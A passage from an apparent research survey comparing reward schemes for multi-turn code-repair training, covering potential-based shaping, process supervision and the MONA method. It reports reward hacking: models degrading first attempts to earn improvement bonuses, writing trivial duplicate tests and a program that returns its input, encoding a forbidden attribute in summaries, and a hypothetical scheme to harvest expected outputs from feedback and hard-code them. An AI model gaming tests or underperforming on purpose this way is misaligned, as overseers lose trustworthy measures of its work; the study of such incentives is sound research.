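MERS and Kevin's sum both count the repairs that follow an attempt, but with pass rates as scores they still rank B above A. B itself passes two more tests than A, which outweighs the slightly better average score of A's repairs at any discount between 0 and 1. If wrong programs scored zero, as they do in Kevin's actual training, both rules would rank A higher. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much partial credit a rule gives as well as on how many later turns it counts.

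The ReVeal row assumes that the reward for a program's own tests runs from 0 to 1. If that reward were multiplied by five, as the outcome reward is, B would lead 6.0 to 5.75.

### When failing first pays

Rewarding repairs could let a model score higher by writing a bad program first and fixing it afterwards. Suppose SCoRe's bonus counts towards the first attempt as well as the second. With $\alpha = 10$, two correct answers then receive a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one receives 11. Failing first gives a higher reward whenever $\alpha$ is above 1, the range that *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* recommends. If the bonus counts only for the second attempt, the incentive disappears, because the first answer can no longer change. Cho and colleagues describe SCoRe as working in this second way.

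In principle, CoCoS rewards a model more for repairing a wrong program than for writing two correct ones. Its reward simplifies to $r_2 - 0.5r_1$, so a wrong program followed by a correct one earns 1, while two correct programs earn 0.5. In the extreme case, $\gamma = 0$, the reward counts only the improvement, and Cho and colleagues found that the model often made its first program worse to increase that improvement. With $\gamma = 1$, the reward depends only on the second program, and the model did not learn to correct itself.

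MARS gives a failed attempt that is later repaired the same reward as an immediate success, but no more. An undiscounted final reward does the same, though only when the single repair works. Suppose a program scores 1 if it works and 0 otherwise, and each repair succeeds with probability 0.3. Under the final reward, a failed first attempt is worth 0.3 on average, which is 0.7 less than an immediate success. Under MARS with eight repairs, it is worth 0.94, only 0.06 less. MERS separates the two more clearly, because a program that passes no tests gets at most 0.5 even if all its repairs succeed.

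Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out when an added reward is safe. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add

$$F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

to the reward at each turn. Over a whole episode, the terms cancel in pairs:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1).$$

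If the potential is 0 once the episode is over, the added rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_1)$. This sum depends only on the problem, so the model can't change it and the best policy stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, no other kind of added reward preserves the best policy in every task.

For code repair, a natural potential is $\alpha$ times the pass rate of the latest program, starting at 0. With two turns and $\gamma = 1$, the first program receives a bonus of $\alpha r_1$, and the second loses the same amount when the potential returns to 0. If the second program instead receives $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, the bonuses total $\alpha r_2$. This is no longer neutral, but it only adds weight to the final pass rate. SCoRe's formula omits the first bonus, $\alpha r_1$, which creates an incentive to fail first if both attempts share the remaining bonus.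 ReVeal includes the first bonus, so its program rewards add up to the pass rate of the last program and create no such incentive.

The theorem also limits what a safe bonus can achieve. If each turn's return includes all later bonuses, the bonus leaves every program's advantage unchanged, so it cannot make training prefer A to B. It can only make learning faster or less noisy. The best potential for that purpose would be the true value function, which measures how likely the model is to succeed from the current turn. The pass rate is a poor substitute when a program like A is easier to repair than one like B.

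### What happened to first attempts

Most of the papers report first attempts separately, so readers can check whether those attempts got worse. Kevin's scores are speeds relative to the baseline, and its first column uses the best of 128 single attempts. The other scores are shares of problems solved.

| Training | First attempt | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 on HumanEval, untrained | 37.2% | 46.0% |
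| The same with MARS | 45.5% | 52.2% |
| Kevin's base model, trained on single attempts | 0.70× | 0.85× |
| Kevin | 0.65× | 1.10× |
| ReVeal on LiveCodeBench, outcome reward only | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| The same plus program rewards | 30.7% | 38.0% |
| The same plus program and test-writing rewards | 34.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen on MBPP, training only the second attempt | 46.4% | 48.6% |
| CoCoS | 45.0% | 54.2% |
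| ExecCritic, no bonus for immediate success | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| ExecCritic, with the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% |

With MARS, first attempts improved by 1.2 to 9.4 points on both benchmarks for all three models that *MURPHY* reports. One likely reason is that the same model writes first attempts and repairs, so practice at one helps with the other. In support of this, Cho and colleagues found that training only the second attempt raised their Qwen model's first-attempt score from 9.0% to 46.4%. Much of that gain was probably recovery from a poor start, since the original model had scored 43.8% with three examples in its prompt. Using the same model for both may also explain why CoCoS did not ruin first attempts despite its formula, since a model can hardly improve the second of two nearly identical programs without improving the first.

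Other results suggest a trade-off. When limited to single attempts, Kevin found correct kernels for more tasks than the model trained on single attempts, 76% against 73%, but its kernels were slightly slower. In ReVeal, adding only the program rewards lowered the first-attempt score by 2.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.8 on CodeContests, while the final scores rose by 1.9 and 0.8. The reward gives no incentive to fail first, so something else must explain this drop, which disappeared when Jin and colleagues also rewarded the tests.

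The ExecCritic comparison is the most direct because it changes only the bonus for immediate success. Without the bonus, first patches were worse than those from standard training with no revision rounds, which scored 68.7%. With the bonus, first patches nearly matched that score, and the final result also improved. Tao and colleagues suggest that the bonus discourages the agent from submitting an incomplete patch and waiting for feedback. The differences are only one or two points, but they don't suggest that rewarding early success makes an agent worse at repair.

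## Whether separate credit for each turn trains better models

Few experiments compare these rules directly. Wang and colleagues compared VeRPO, which grades each turn by its own tests, with GRPO rewarded only for the final result. *MURPHY* compares its tree of repairs with GRPO-MT, and Chen and colleagues compared COBALT's scores with those Wang and colleagues had published. The method with separate credit for each turn scored higher in every comparison, but the methods also differed in other ways.

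| | VeRPO and GRPO | MURPHY and GRPO-MT | COBALT and published scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3 8B and 4B | OLMo-2 7B, Qwen3 1.7B and 4B | Qwen3 8B |
| Training problems | 7,436 from TACO | 1,000 from KodCode | 5,853 from TACO for COBALT |
| Turns in training | up to 4 | up to 2 | up to 3 for COBALT |
| Turns in testing | up to 4 | up to 3 or 5 | 4 |
| Samples in training | 10 episodes per problem | up to 72 programs per problem, 144 for GRPO-MT | 16 programs per partial trajectory |
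| Reported spread | none | three runs | three random subsets of the answers |

### VeRPO's lead over GRPO

On Qwen3-8B, VeRPO scored 3.12 points higher than GRPO on average over six benchmarks. Nearly half of that comes from the Codeforces problems in CodeElo, where the lead was 8.83 points. On the other five benchmarks it averaged about two points. Wang and colleagues also removed each of VeRPO's two terms in turn:

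| Training | CodeElo | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, final result only | 31.61% | 30.50% | 43.32% |
| VeRPO without the turn term | 34.68% | 30.64% | 44.25% |
| VeRPO without the final-result term | 37.62% | 31.14% | 45.18% |
| VeRPO | 40.44% | 33.07% | 45.69% |

The turn term matters more than the final-result term on all three. Yet the version without the turn term still beats GRPO by 3.07 points on CodeElo, even though it gives every turn in an episode the same credit. It differs from GRPO in its small discount for late success, and perhaps in how it scales the advantages. Scaling does affect the results, since dividing VeRPO's advantages by the standard deviation lowered its CodeElo score to 38.05%. So about a third of the 8.83 points does not come from credit for individual turns.

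The remaining 5.76 points reflect two changes, because the turn term both introduces partial credit and gives each turn its own share of it. Partial credit can help without being divided among turns. When Wang and colleagues trained and tested on single attempts, where there is only one turn to credit, VeRPO still led GRPO by 1.26 points on average. The large gain from partial credit in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* also came without extra training steps or episodes. A run that gave the last program's weighted score to every turn would separate the two effects, but Wang and colleagues' ablations don't include such a run.

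They also report no repeated training runs, and their results on a second model suggest that scores vary a lot. On Qwen3-4B, VeRPO led by 6.29 points on LiveCodeBench and 2.86 on CodeElo, but on the 8-billion-parameter model it led by 2.57 and 8.83. The smaller model also beat the larger one on LiveCodeBench, 36.34% to 33.07%. In a plot of CodeElo scores during training, GRPO reaches about 34%, which would cut VeRPO's 8.83-point lead to roughly six. VeRPO's average lead is similar on both models (3.12 and 3.53 points), so some benefit is probably real, but the 8.83-point lead alone is weak evidence.

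### MURPHY's lead over GRPO-MT

MURPHY, using the maximum rule, scored highest in every multi-turn comparison below. The first six rows allow up to three attempts, and the last two allow up to five.

| Model and benchmark | Untrained | GRPO-MT | μCode | MURPHY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B, HumanEval | 46.0 ± 0.4 | 41.9 ± 0.9 | 41.5 ± 1.1 | 52.2 ± 2.0 |
| OLMo-2 7B, MBPP | 29.6 ± 0.3 | 33.6 ± 0.7 | 31.6 ± 0.6 | 39.7 ± 1.3 |
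| Qwen3-1.7B, HumanEval | 80.1 ± 1.3 | 82.1 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.7 | 86.6 ± 1.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MBPP | 53.9 ± 3.5 | 58.5 ± 1.0 | 56.2 ± 0.6 | 62.0 ± 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, HumanEval | 93.5 ± 0.9 | 93.8 ± 1.0 | 94.1 ± 1.5 | 95.7 ± 0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MBPP | 70.9 ± 1.0 | 71.4 ± 0.7 | 71.9 ± 0.1 | 73.3 ± 1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench medium | 61.7 ± 1.4 | 60.6 ± 1.9 | 63.2 ± 0.8 | 67.6 ± 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench hard | 19.2 ± 1.0 | 19.1 ± 1.0 | 20.1 ± 1.5 | 24.3 ± 0.4 |

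*MURPHY* reports its largest gain, 6.20 points on HumanEval, measured against the untrained OLMo model because GRPO-MT and μCode both made that model worse. The lead over GRPO-MT is 10.4 points. On medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems, MURPHY leads μCode by 4.38 and 4.20 points and GRPO-MT by 7.0 and 5.2. ReVeal, using its own prompts, scored 61.6% and 19.1% on these problems and took about 23 hours to train, compared with 11 for MURPHY. μCode, which treats each turn separately, is not consistently better or worse than GRPO-MT.

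Extra compute doesn't explain MURPHY's lead. If half the first attempts fail, GRPO-MT writes 108 programs per problem (72 first attempts and 36 repairs) and MURPHY writes 40 (8 and 32). *MURPHY* describes the budgets as matched, but by this count GRPO-MT's was larger. MURPHY also stayed ahead when the training set grew from 1,000 to 4,000 problems, by an average of 3.9 points on HumanEval and 5.1 on MBPP.

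A weak baseline may explain part of MURPHY's advantage. GRPO-MT training changed Qwen3-4B's four scores in the table by about a point at most, and two of them fell. Both methods used the same learning rate and drift penalty, which may have suited MURPHY better.

MURPHY's comparison groups may also help, since they give second attempts a fairer baseline even if no credit flows back to the first. A control run could isolate this effect by keeping the tree but rewarding each first attempt only by its own pass rate. *MURPHY* doesn't include that run, and the evidence from its averaging rule is mixed. On OLMo, the rule tied with GRPO-MT on HumanEval and led by 0.8 points on MBPP. On Qwen3-1.7B, it led by 3.5 points on HumanEval and 2.4 on MBPP.

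The spreads in the table probably understate the uncertainty, because the three runs seem to be three tests of one trained model, and a second training run might differ by more. The untrained models have spreads too, which can only come from repeated testing. *MURPHY* also mentions retesting the same GRPO-MT checkpoint for Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 82.1% on HumanEval in one set of tests and 81.1% in another.

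*BoostAPR* (2026), which trains models to repair bugs in software projects, gives some idea of how large a gain must be to be distinguishable from chance. Adding credit for individual edited lines raised the score from 38.3 ± 0.3% to 40.7 ± 0.5% across three random seeds, a gain larger than the variation between training runs. But in one pair of runs, tested on 500 bugs, the model with line-level credit fixed 30 that the other missed and missed 18 that the other fixed. *BoostAPR* reports a p-value of 0.049 for this difference, although the standard two-sided test on those counts gives about 0.08. A gain of 2.4 points on 500 problems can therefore be borderline when only one pair of models is compared. MURPHY's 1.6-point lead with Qwen3-4B on HumanEval amounts to fewer than three of its 164 problems.

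### COBALT and the published scores

With four programs per problem, COBALT scored 34.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with published scores of 30.5% for GRPO and 33.1% for VeRPO. All three scores are for Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues warn that the comparison is not controlled, because the training data and optimization settings differ.

The tests also differ. Wang and colleagues list LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to April 2025, while Chen and colleagues used only the 175 from January to April 2025 and removed the example tests from the problem statements. Removing the examples makes the first attempt harder and the feedback more useful, since a failing public test can reveal an example that the statement would normally contain. This may partly explain why COBALT started lower, at 26.8% against 28.4% for GRPO and 29.1% for VeRPO, and then gained 8.1 points over the next three turns, while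 GRPO gained 2.1 and VeRPO gained 4.0. Other differences worked against COBALT, such as its limit of about 6,000 tokens per response, compared with 16,000 for VeRPO.

Scores from different papers can differ by much more than the training methods could plausibly explain. MURPHY's Qwen3-1.7B solved 45.4% of LiveCodeBench version 6 with three attempts, while VeRPO's Qwen3-8B solved 33.1% of nominally the same version with four attempts. Better credit assignment is very unlikely to make up for using a model almost five times smaller, so most of this gap must come from differences in the problems, prompts and other test conditions.

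The stronger argument for COBALT is that it uses less compute. Chen and colleagues estimate that it takes 16.9 seconds per training example on four GPUs, compared with 26.7 seconds on eight for VeRPO, which is about a third of the GPU time. However, one COBALT example trains a single turn, and the estimate leaves out the compute needed to collect the partial trajectories.

### Changing only the discount

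*Dr. Kernel* (2026) comes closest to isolating credit for later turns. It trains Qwen3-8B-Base to write GPU kernels over three turns, with 16 episodes per task. Each kernel earns a reward for being correct and fast. The main run also credits the first kernel with the full rewards of later kernels ($\gamma = 1$). A second run changes only this setting, removing the credit for later kernels ($\gamma = 0$), which substantially lowered the quality of first kernels.

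This result is surprising, because with $\gamma = 0$ the first kernel's reward is exactly what the first-turn score measures. *Dr. Kernel* suggests that crediting later turns encourages the model to write better starting points. A good first kernel that the model keeps and refines earns its reward again on the second and third turns. This makes the first-turn advantages larger, so training puts more weight on first kernels. If that is what happened, the benefit came from rewarding good first kernels more strongly rather than from finding failures that are easy to repair. The benefit might not carry over to ordinary code repair, where a correct program ends the episode.

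One pair of runs is also weak evidence. In another comparison, *Dr. Kernel* replaced GRPO's baseline with the average of the episodes other than the one being scored. If all 16 episodes are valid, this only multiplies every advantage by 16/15, and the factor is larger when fewer are valid. Yet the scores improved at every turn, and training with GRPO stopped improving after about 200 steps. Either small changes in scale matter a lot in this setting, or training runs vary considerably.

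No matching test of a purely final reward exists for kernels. Baronio and colleagues rejected RLEF's last-turn reward because a model can break a working kernel while trying to speed it up. *MusaCoder* (2026) goes further and ties the whole episode's reward to the first kernel's score, on the grounds that rewarding only the best turn would make the model depend on feedback.

### Null results from other tasks

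Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, studied how episode-level GRPO affects individual turns. On a multi-turn programming task, the reward for the final result rose by 0.331 during training, while the average reward per turn fell by 0.097. Given the same history, the trained Qwen3-4B model wrote better programs than the untrained one in only 46.8% of cases. Training can evidently make a model better at finishing the task without improving the programs it writes at each turn, which turn-level rewards are meant to improve.

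They then tried finer credit on two other tasks. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, a computer can calculate the exact value of every move. Rewarding moves by these values kept performance steadier when the model had fewer turns, and so did GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also assigns credit to individual steps. On the tool-use benchmark BFCL, where no exact values exist, GiGPO and PPO did about as well as GRPO. Code repair falls somewhere between these two tasks, because tests can grade the current program precisely but don't measure how easy it will be to repair.

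*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) found that separate credit for each turn slightly lowered scores. On multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-4B scored 33.00% with turn-level advantages and 35.62% with one advantage for the whole episode. But the turn-level version, which the paper calls naïve, used no baseline. A turn with a reward of zero got an advantage of +0.5, so training reinforced turns that had achieved nothing.

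Episode length may also matter. When *Beyond Monolithic Architectures* (2026) removed the turn-level rewards from a system of search agents, scores fell by an average of 3.91% on questions that needed one step of research and 15.23% on questions that needed several. Repair training usually has two to four turns, so separate credit may help less there. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the AppWorld agent described earlier learned well from a final reward in episodes that lasted dozens of turns.

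### Two opposite rules that both help

MURPHY passes credit between turns and VeRPO does not, but both beat GRPO with a final reward. They have not been tested against each other. VeRPO beat GRPO on CodeElo even without its final-result term, although that version would favour program B over program A, while MURPHY's maximum rule favours A. Since two rules that favour different programs both produced gains, the gains probably did not come mainly from reinforcing the right first attempts.

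A simpler explanation is that both methods give GRPO a clearer signal, VeRPO through partial credit and MURPHY by comparing repairs of the same program. To test this, researchers could train several models on MURPHY's tree with the same tests, comparison groups and number of programs, varying only whether a first attempt earns its own pass rate, the average result of its repairs or the best of them. If all three rewards worked equally well, passing credit between turns would not explain why MURPHY works.

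## Whether test results at every turn count as process supervision

Much of the interest in process supervision comes from safety rather than test scores. A model rewarded for how it works should have less reason to reach good results by bad means. Repair training that grades every turn looks like process supervision and, if it is, might bring the same benefit. Whether it qualifies depends on which part of the original idea was essential.

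### What the first papers meant by a step

Uesato and colleagues defined a step as one line of a written solution to a grade-school word problem, with the answer on the last line. They wanted to judge every line because a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model's solution claimed that "there are 2 days in a day" but still gave the correct answer, 12.

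They measured this with the trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one wrong step. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of the answers wrong, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate human solutions. But its trace error was 19.8%, against 11.4% for the model trained on human solutions. The size of this gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 19.8% would be 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7% if only one did.

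Lightman and colleagues also treated each line as a step, but used harder mathematics. People labelled about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict these labels. When it chose among 100 solutions to each question from recent science and mathematics exams, it was right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. They did not use the reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. They argued that step labels show exactly where a solution went wrong, and that they reward reasoning people endorse instead of treating a good result as evidence of good reasoning.

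The second reason predates both papers. Uesato and colleagues note that the distinction had already appeared in blog posts and informal discussion. There, a step was a larger part of a long task that makes sense by itself, such as finding the relevant studies for a medical question. The results of long tasks can be slow or impossible to observe. Safety researchers also worried that a capable system trained on results would eventually find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work.

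### Is a complete program a step?

There are two good reasons to call test results at every turn process supervision. First, Uesato and colleagues say in a footnote that their distinction between process and outcome supervision applies to any sequence of actions. A trainer can reward the actions one by one or for the results they lead to, and a program in a repair episode is one of several actions that come before the final result. Second, the test results show which attempt failed, which is part of what step labels do in mathematics.

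However, the tests only run the finished program. Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before the code, and the training update reinforces that reasoning along with the program. A model could make two errors that cancel out and still earn the full reward, much as in the face-mask solution. Better tests would not catch these errors, because the program is correct. They would catch a wrong program like the first one in RLEF's example episode, whose formula would have passed any set of tests in which *r* was always odd.

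The fact that the tests can be automated also suggests that they grade outcomes. Lightman and colleagues could check final answers without people, but saw no simple way to automate the labels for steps. A test runner can grade every turn because every turn ends in finished code.

### Four questions behind one label

The disagreement is easier to settle if we ask separately how often training gives a reward, what is evaluated, who or what evaluates it, and whether later results affect the reward for earlier turns.

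| Method | How often | What it judges | Judge | Do later results reach earlier turns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step labels in mathematics | Every line | Reasoning | People, or a model trained on their labels | No |
| RLEF | Once, at the end | Final program | Public and private tests | Yes |
| μCode | Every turn | Each program | Tests, and a verifier trained on their results | No, but a later program can become the target for earlier turns |
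| COBALT | Every turn | Each program | Hidden tests | No |
| VeRPO | Every turn and at the end | Each program | Tests | Only through the final-result term |
| MURPHY | Every turn | Each program | Tests | Yes, from the repairs |

(The table leaves out RLEF's small penalty for invalid code.)

Feedback frequency is a weak definition of process supervision, because the term excludes very little if any signal that varies between steps qualifies. *VeriGate* (2026) describes outcome and process rewards as differing in granularity. If that were the only difference, every method in the table except RLEF would count as process supervision. Zhu and colleagues say that PPO provides a process-level signal because its value function gives denser feedback, and by that standard RLEF counts too, although its main reward arrives once. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that any policy's advantage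 function can serve as an optimal process reward model, given a verifier or a way to continue episodes from intermediate states.

More frequent signals don't reliably help either. Zhu and colleagues saw steadier performance with finer credit in FrozenLake, but not in multi-turn programming or database queries, where single steps are harder to judge reliably. The main theorem of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* also suggests that frequency has limits as an explanation. It shows that, under standard assumptions about the data, learning from outcomes requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps. With four turns, though, even a factor of four squared would mean sixteen times as much data, so the choice could still matter in practice.

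All five repair methods score programs rather than reasoning, so none is process supervision as Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues use the term. "Turn-level outcome supervision" would describe four of them better.

An experiment by Lightman and colleagues shows that whether a reward depends on the reasoning matters separately from how often it is given. They trained small reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label: one for each step, one for the whole solution from a large model that had learned to check steps, and one for the whole solution from checking the answer. Step labels worked best, but whole-solution labels from the large model worked noticeably better than those from answer checking, because the large model could mark down a solution that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

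Training on multi-turn tasks can also take conduct into account. *C3* (Jian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) looks for undesirable behaviour within successful episodes and reduces the positive credit for those passages, without changing the task reward. This improved results on several benchmarks. Turning the same judgements into turn-level or final rewards did not consistently help, so how the judgements enter the update also matters.

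In mathematics, rewarding results can sometimes teach good reasoning indirectly. Uesato and colleagues trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and its own training labels only 77% of the time. Training against this reward model instead of the final answers cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and warn that this may not hold elsewhere. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports the warning. Models rewarded only for their final verdict on a solution became better at finding its first error, but in agent tasks the gains were smaller and less even, at 2.5 to 5.4 points. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action,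 which leaves no wrong step to find. μCode's verifier might learn to recognize sound code in a similar way, but it receives only the problem and the program, so it cannot check the reasoning that came before.

This may not matter to many users. Unlike a student, who needs the steps of a solution, someone who wants a working program may never read the model's reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of the result is available.

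Whether a method counts as process supervision depends more on what the judge examines than on whether the judge is a person. The original work relied on people who understood the task, which a test runner does not. But Lightman and colleagues used a large model to label steps in their smaller experiments, so an automatic judge doesn't disqualify a method. A human judge doesn't guarantee process supervision either, because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a person rating an intermediate step might simply look at what it led to.

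The literature on process supervision disagrees about whether a step's reward should include later results. When Uesato and colleagues trained a model with step ratings, they treated each step as a separate episode. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one with the highest rating and moved on. But *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines process supervision as step rewards added up over all later steps. It shows that the best behaviour under these sums is also best for the final result only if every action that is worse for the result has a lower sum than the best action. Summed pass rates can break this condition, as in the earlier example where three nearly correct programs together earned more than an immediate solution.

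### Rewarding a step without its consequences

Adding up later rewards also gives the model a reason to prepare for them, for good or ill. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study the bad cases. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want. They call it multi-step when at least two steps are necessary and neither would be enough alone. Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, changes what each step tries to maximize:

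$$\text{ordinary training: } r_t + \mathbb{E}[r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T], \qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + r^A_t.$$

The approval $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, which the overseer must make without seeing what follows. MONA sets the discount $\gamma$ to 0 and uses this estimate in place of the future rewards that the zero discount removes.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a model trained this way has no incentive, when choosing a step, to influence later states or rewards. It can still gain by fooling the current judge. The proof also doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because the model could by chance take a step that helps it later.

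### The test-writing experiment

In Farquhar and colleagues' coding experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash read a short Python problem, wrote ten unit tests, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered, and this rating had a weight of 0.1. The program's reward was the share of these tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran ordinary training and MONA with ten random seeds each. Both methods used the same rewards, but only ordinary training counted the program's reward towards the tests that came before it.

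After about 500 training steps, the ordinary model was cheating openly. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. Every test was valid and correct, so the rating gave no reason to avoid them. Returning `A` instead of `sorted(A)` also saved eight characters, worth 0.016. Later the model settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The MONA model simply sorted the list. It earned less reward during training but did better on held-out tests. (The results appear as curves, without final scores.)

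MONA did not reward varied tests either, because ten copies of an easy test and ten different tests could earn the same rating. It only removed the incentive to make the tests easy. The two models' tests differed before the cheating became obvious. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested sentences and single letters. Both models got some expected outputs wrong.

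The setting is somewhat artificial. The prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini was otherwise too good at these problems to improve. Without that instruction, the ordinary model still learned to cheat, but the MONA model learned nothing new.

Both models received a reward at each step, so the experiment also shows that frequent rewards do not prevent this kind of cheating. Farquhar and colleagues make the same criticism of process supervision in general. If ordinary reinforcement learning still credits earlier steps for later rewards, the model learns a process that both looks good and earns a high final reward, which can hide a bad strategy.

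### Which repair methods share this property

COBALT rewards each attempt without regard to later results, since Chen and colleagues train on one new program at a time. μCode does too, because its relabelling gives a first attempt no credit for what it led to. VeRPO's turn-level term also ignores later results, but Wang and colleagues add credit for the final result to every turn. RLEF and MURPHY pass later results back to earlier turns by design.

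Suppose the same ten tests determine both the feedback and the reward, and the feedback lists the expected output of every failing test. The model could write a program that prints nothing, read all ten answers in the feedback, and then write a program that prints them.

| Reward for the first, empty program | Value | Value of an honest, correct first program |
|---|---|---|
| Own pass rate | 0 | 1 |
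| MURPHY's maximum rule | 1 | 1 |
| MURPHY's averaging rule, γ = 1, if every repair copies the answers | 0.5 | 1 |
| VeRPO's final-result term | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The rule in the first row is the only one under which the empty program earns no reward for setting up the trick. Even under that rule, the second program earns full reward for copying, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA cannot stop hard-coded answers, because by then the cheating takes only one step. Private tests, which RLEF and COBALT use, would largely remove the incentive to cheat under every rule.

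Passing credit from later results back to earlier steps is dangerous mainly when the earlier steps can influence how later ones are scored. In the MONA experiment, the model could choose the tests that scored its own program. ReVeal also passes later results back and has the model write its own tests, but it measures improvement on held-out tests, so tests that find real bugs earn more credit than trivial ones.

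A discount weakens the incentive to prepare for later rewards without removing it. With Kevin's discount of 0.4, the first program still receives 16% of the third program's reward. Farquhar and colleagues suggest a fixed horizon instead, which counts rewards from the next few steps in full and ignores later ones. In a small grid game, longer horizons made success more likely but also increased cheating. Repair episodes are so short that a horizon of two or three turns may cover all of them.

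### Why a test result is not an overseer's approval

A test result can be part of MONA's immediate reward, since running the current program requires no knowledge of later turns. The signal is different in kind when training rates a program by the test results of later ones.

Farquhar and colleagues tried such a rating in another two-step task, where a model summarizes a loan application and then decides from the summary alone whether to accept it. They built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, and penalized summaries that mentioned it. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the result as the approval. The model learned to make its summaries sound more positive or negative depending on nationality, so the cheating returned even though the training was myopic. *MURPHY* rates failed programs in a similar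 way, except that the repairs come from the current model. In MONA's terms, this is close to ordinary reinforcement learning.

Immediate test results avoid this problem but provide no foresight. They rank program B above program A even if A is easier to repair. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best policy if the approval equals the reward that an optimal policy could still earn afterwards. If one-step recoverability holds, this approval is the same for every failed program, so COBALT loses nothing by leaving it out. For an actual model, an overseer could judge which program is easier to repair. A programmer might read A, see a sound algorithm with a small bug, and rate it above B without running any repairs. None of the five repair methods includes such an overseer.

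An overseer who reads the code could also reject a hard-coded answer that passes the tests. But human judgement is expensive, and *VeriGate* warns that learned judges can be biased and vulnerable to reward hacking. Approval also lowers performance, because the model gets no credit for good strategies whose value the overseer cannot foresee. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. For competition problems with thorough hidden tests, test results are probably a better guide than an overseer's judgement. An overseer is more useful when the model writes its own tests, or when the available tests miss much of what the user wants.

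## Whether trained models use the feedback or sample again

The word "repair" suggests that a model reads the test results and corrects what they reveal. A score that rises over several turns doesn't show this, because a model can also gain by ignoring the results and writing a new program each time. Suppose each independent program has a 20% chance of being correct. The chance that at least one of three is correct is

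$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^3 = 48.8\%.$$

The loop also selects the correct program, because it stops as soon as one passes the public tests. The score therefore rises from 20% after one turn to 36% after two and 48.8% after three. If the loop always ran three turns and submitted the last program, the score would stay at 20%.

Imperfect public tests weaken this effect only a little. Suppose another 10% of programs pass the public tests but fail the private ones, so some episodes end early on a wrong program. The final score is then 0.2 × (1 + 0.7 + 0.7²) = 43.8%.

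The repair rate, the share of failures that the next program fixes, can mislead in the opposite direction. The 20% might be an average over two equally large sets of problems, one that the model solves 40% of the time and one that it never solves. The problems left after a failed first attempt are more often ones the model never solves, so a fresh program succeeds only 15% of the time. A model that fixes 18% of its failures would seem to do worse after feedback than before it, although it does better than it would by resampling.

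A model can also beat independent sampling by not repeating itself. Suppose a problem has three plausible approaches, only one of which works. If the model picks one at random each time, at least one of three independent attempts will succeed about 70% of the time. If it tries each approach once, it will always succeed. The model can do this without being told why its earlier programs failed, as long as it is told that they did.

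Training could therefore raise a multi-turn score by teaching the model to write better programs from the problem statement alone, to vary its attempts more, or to do targeted repair, where its changes to the program depend on the content of the feedback.

### Controls that separate repair from resampling

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing what the model sees before it writes the next program.

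| Control | What the model sees | What the comparison with the normal loop tests |
|---|---|---|
| Equal samples | The problem only, for the same number of programs | Whether the loop beats independent attempts |
| No feedback | Its earlier programs and a request for another | Whether knowing the test results helps at all |
| Failed code alone | The failed program and the fact that it failed | Whether the details of the failure help |
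| False feedback | The failed program and results from elsewhere | Whether the next program depends on the details |
| Placebo | The failed program and generic advice laid out like feedback | Whether the content matters, or only the extra text |

The rule for choosing the final program has to stay the same within each comparison. Otherwise, as the arithmetic above shows, a difference in selection can look like a difference in repair.

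If false feedback lowers the score, the model must be reacting to the feedback, but the size of the drop overstates how much true feedback helps. A false error message can lead the model to try to fix a bug that doesn't exist, which is worse than giving it no feedback.

### Early tests on untrained models

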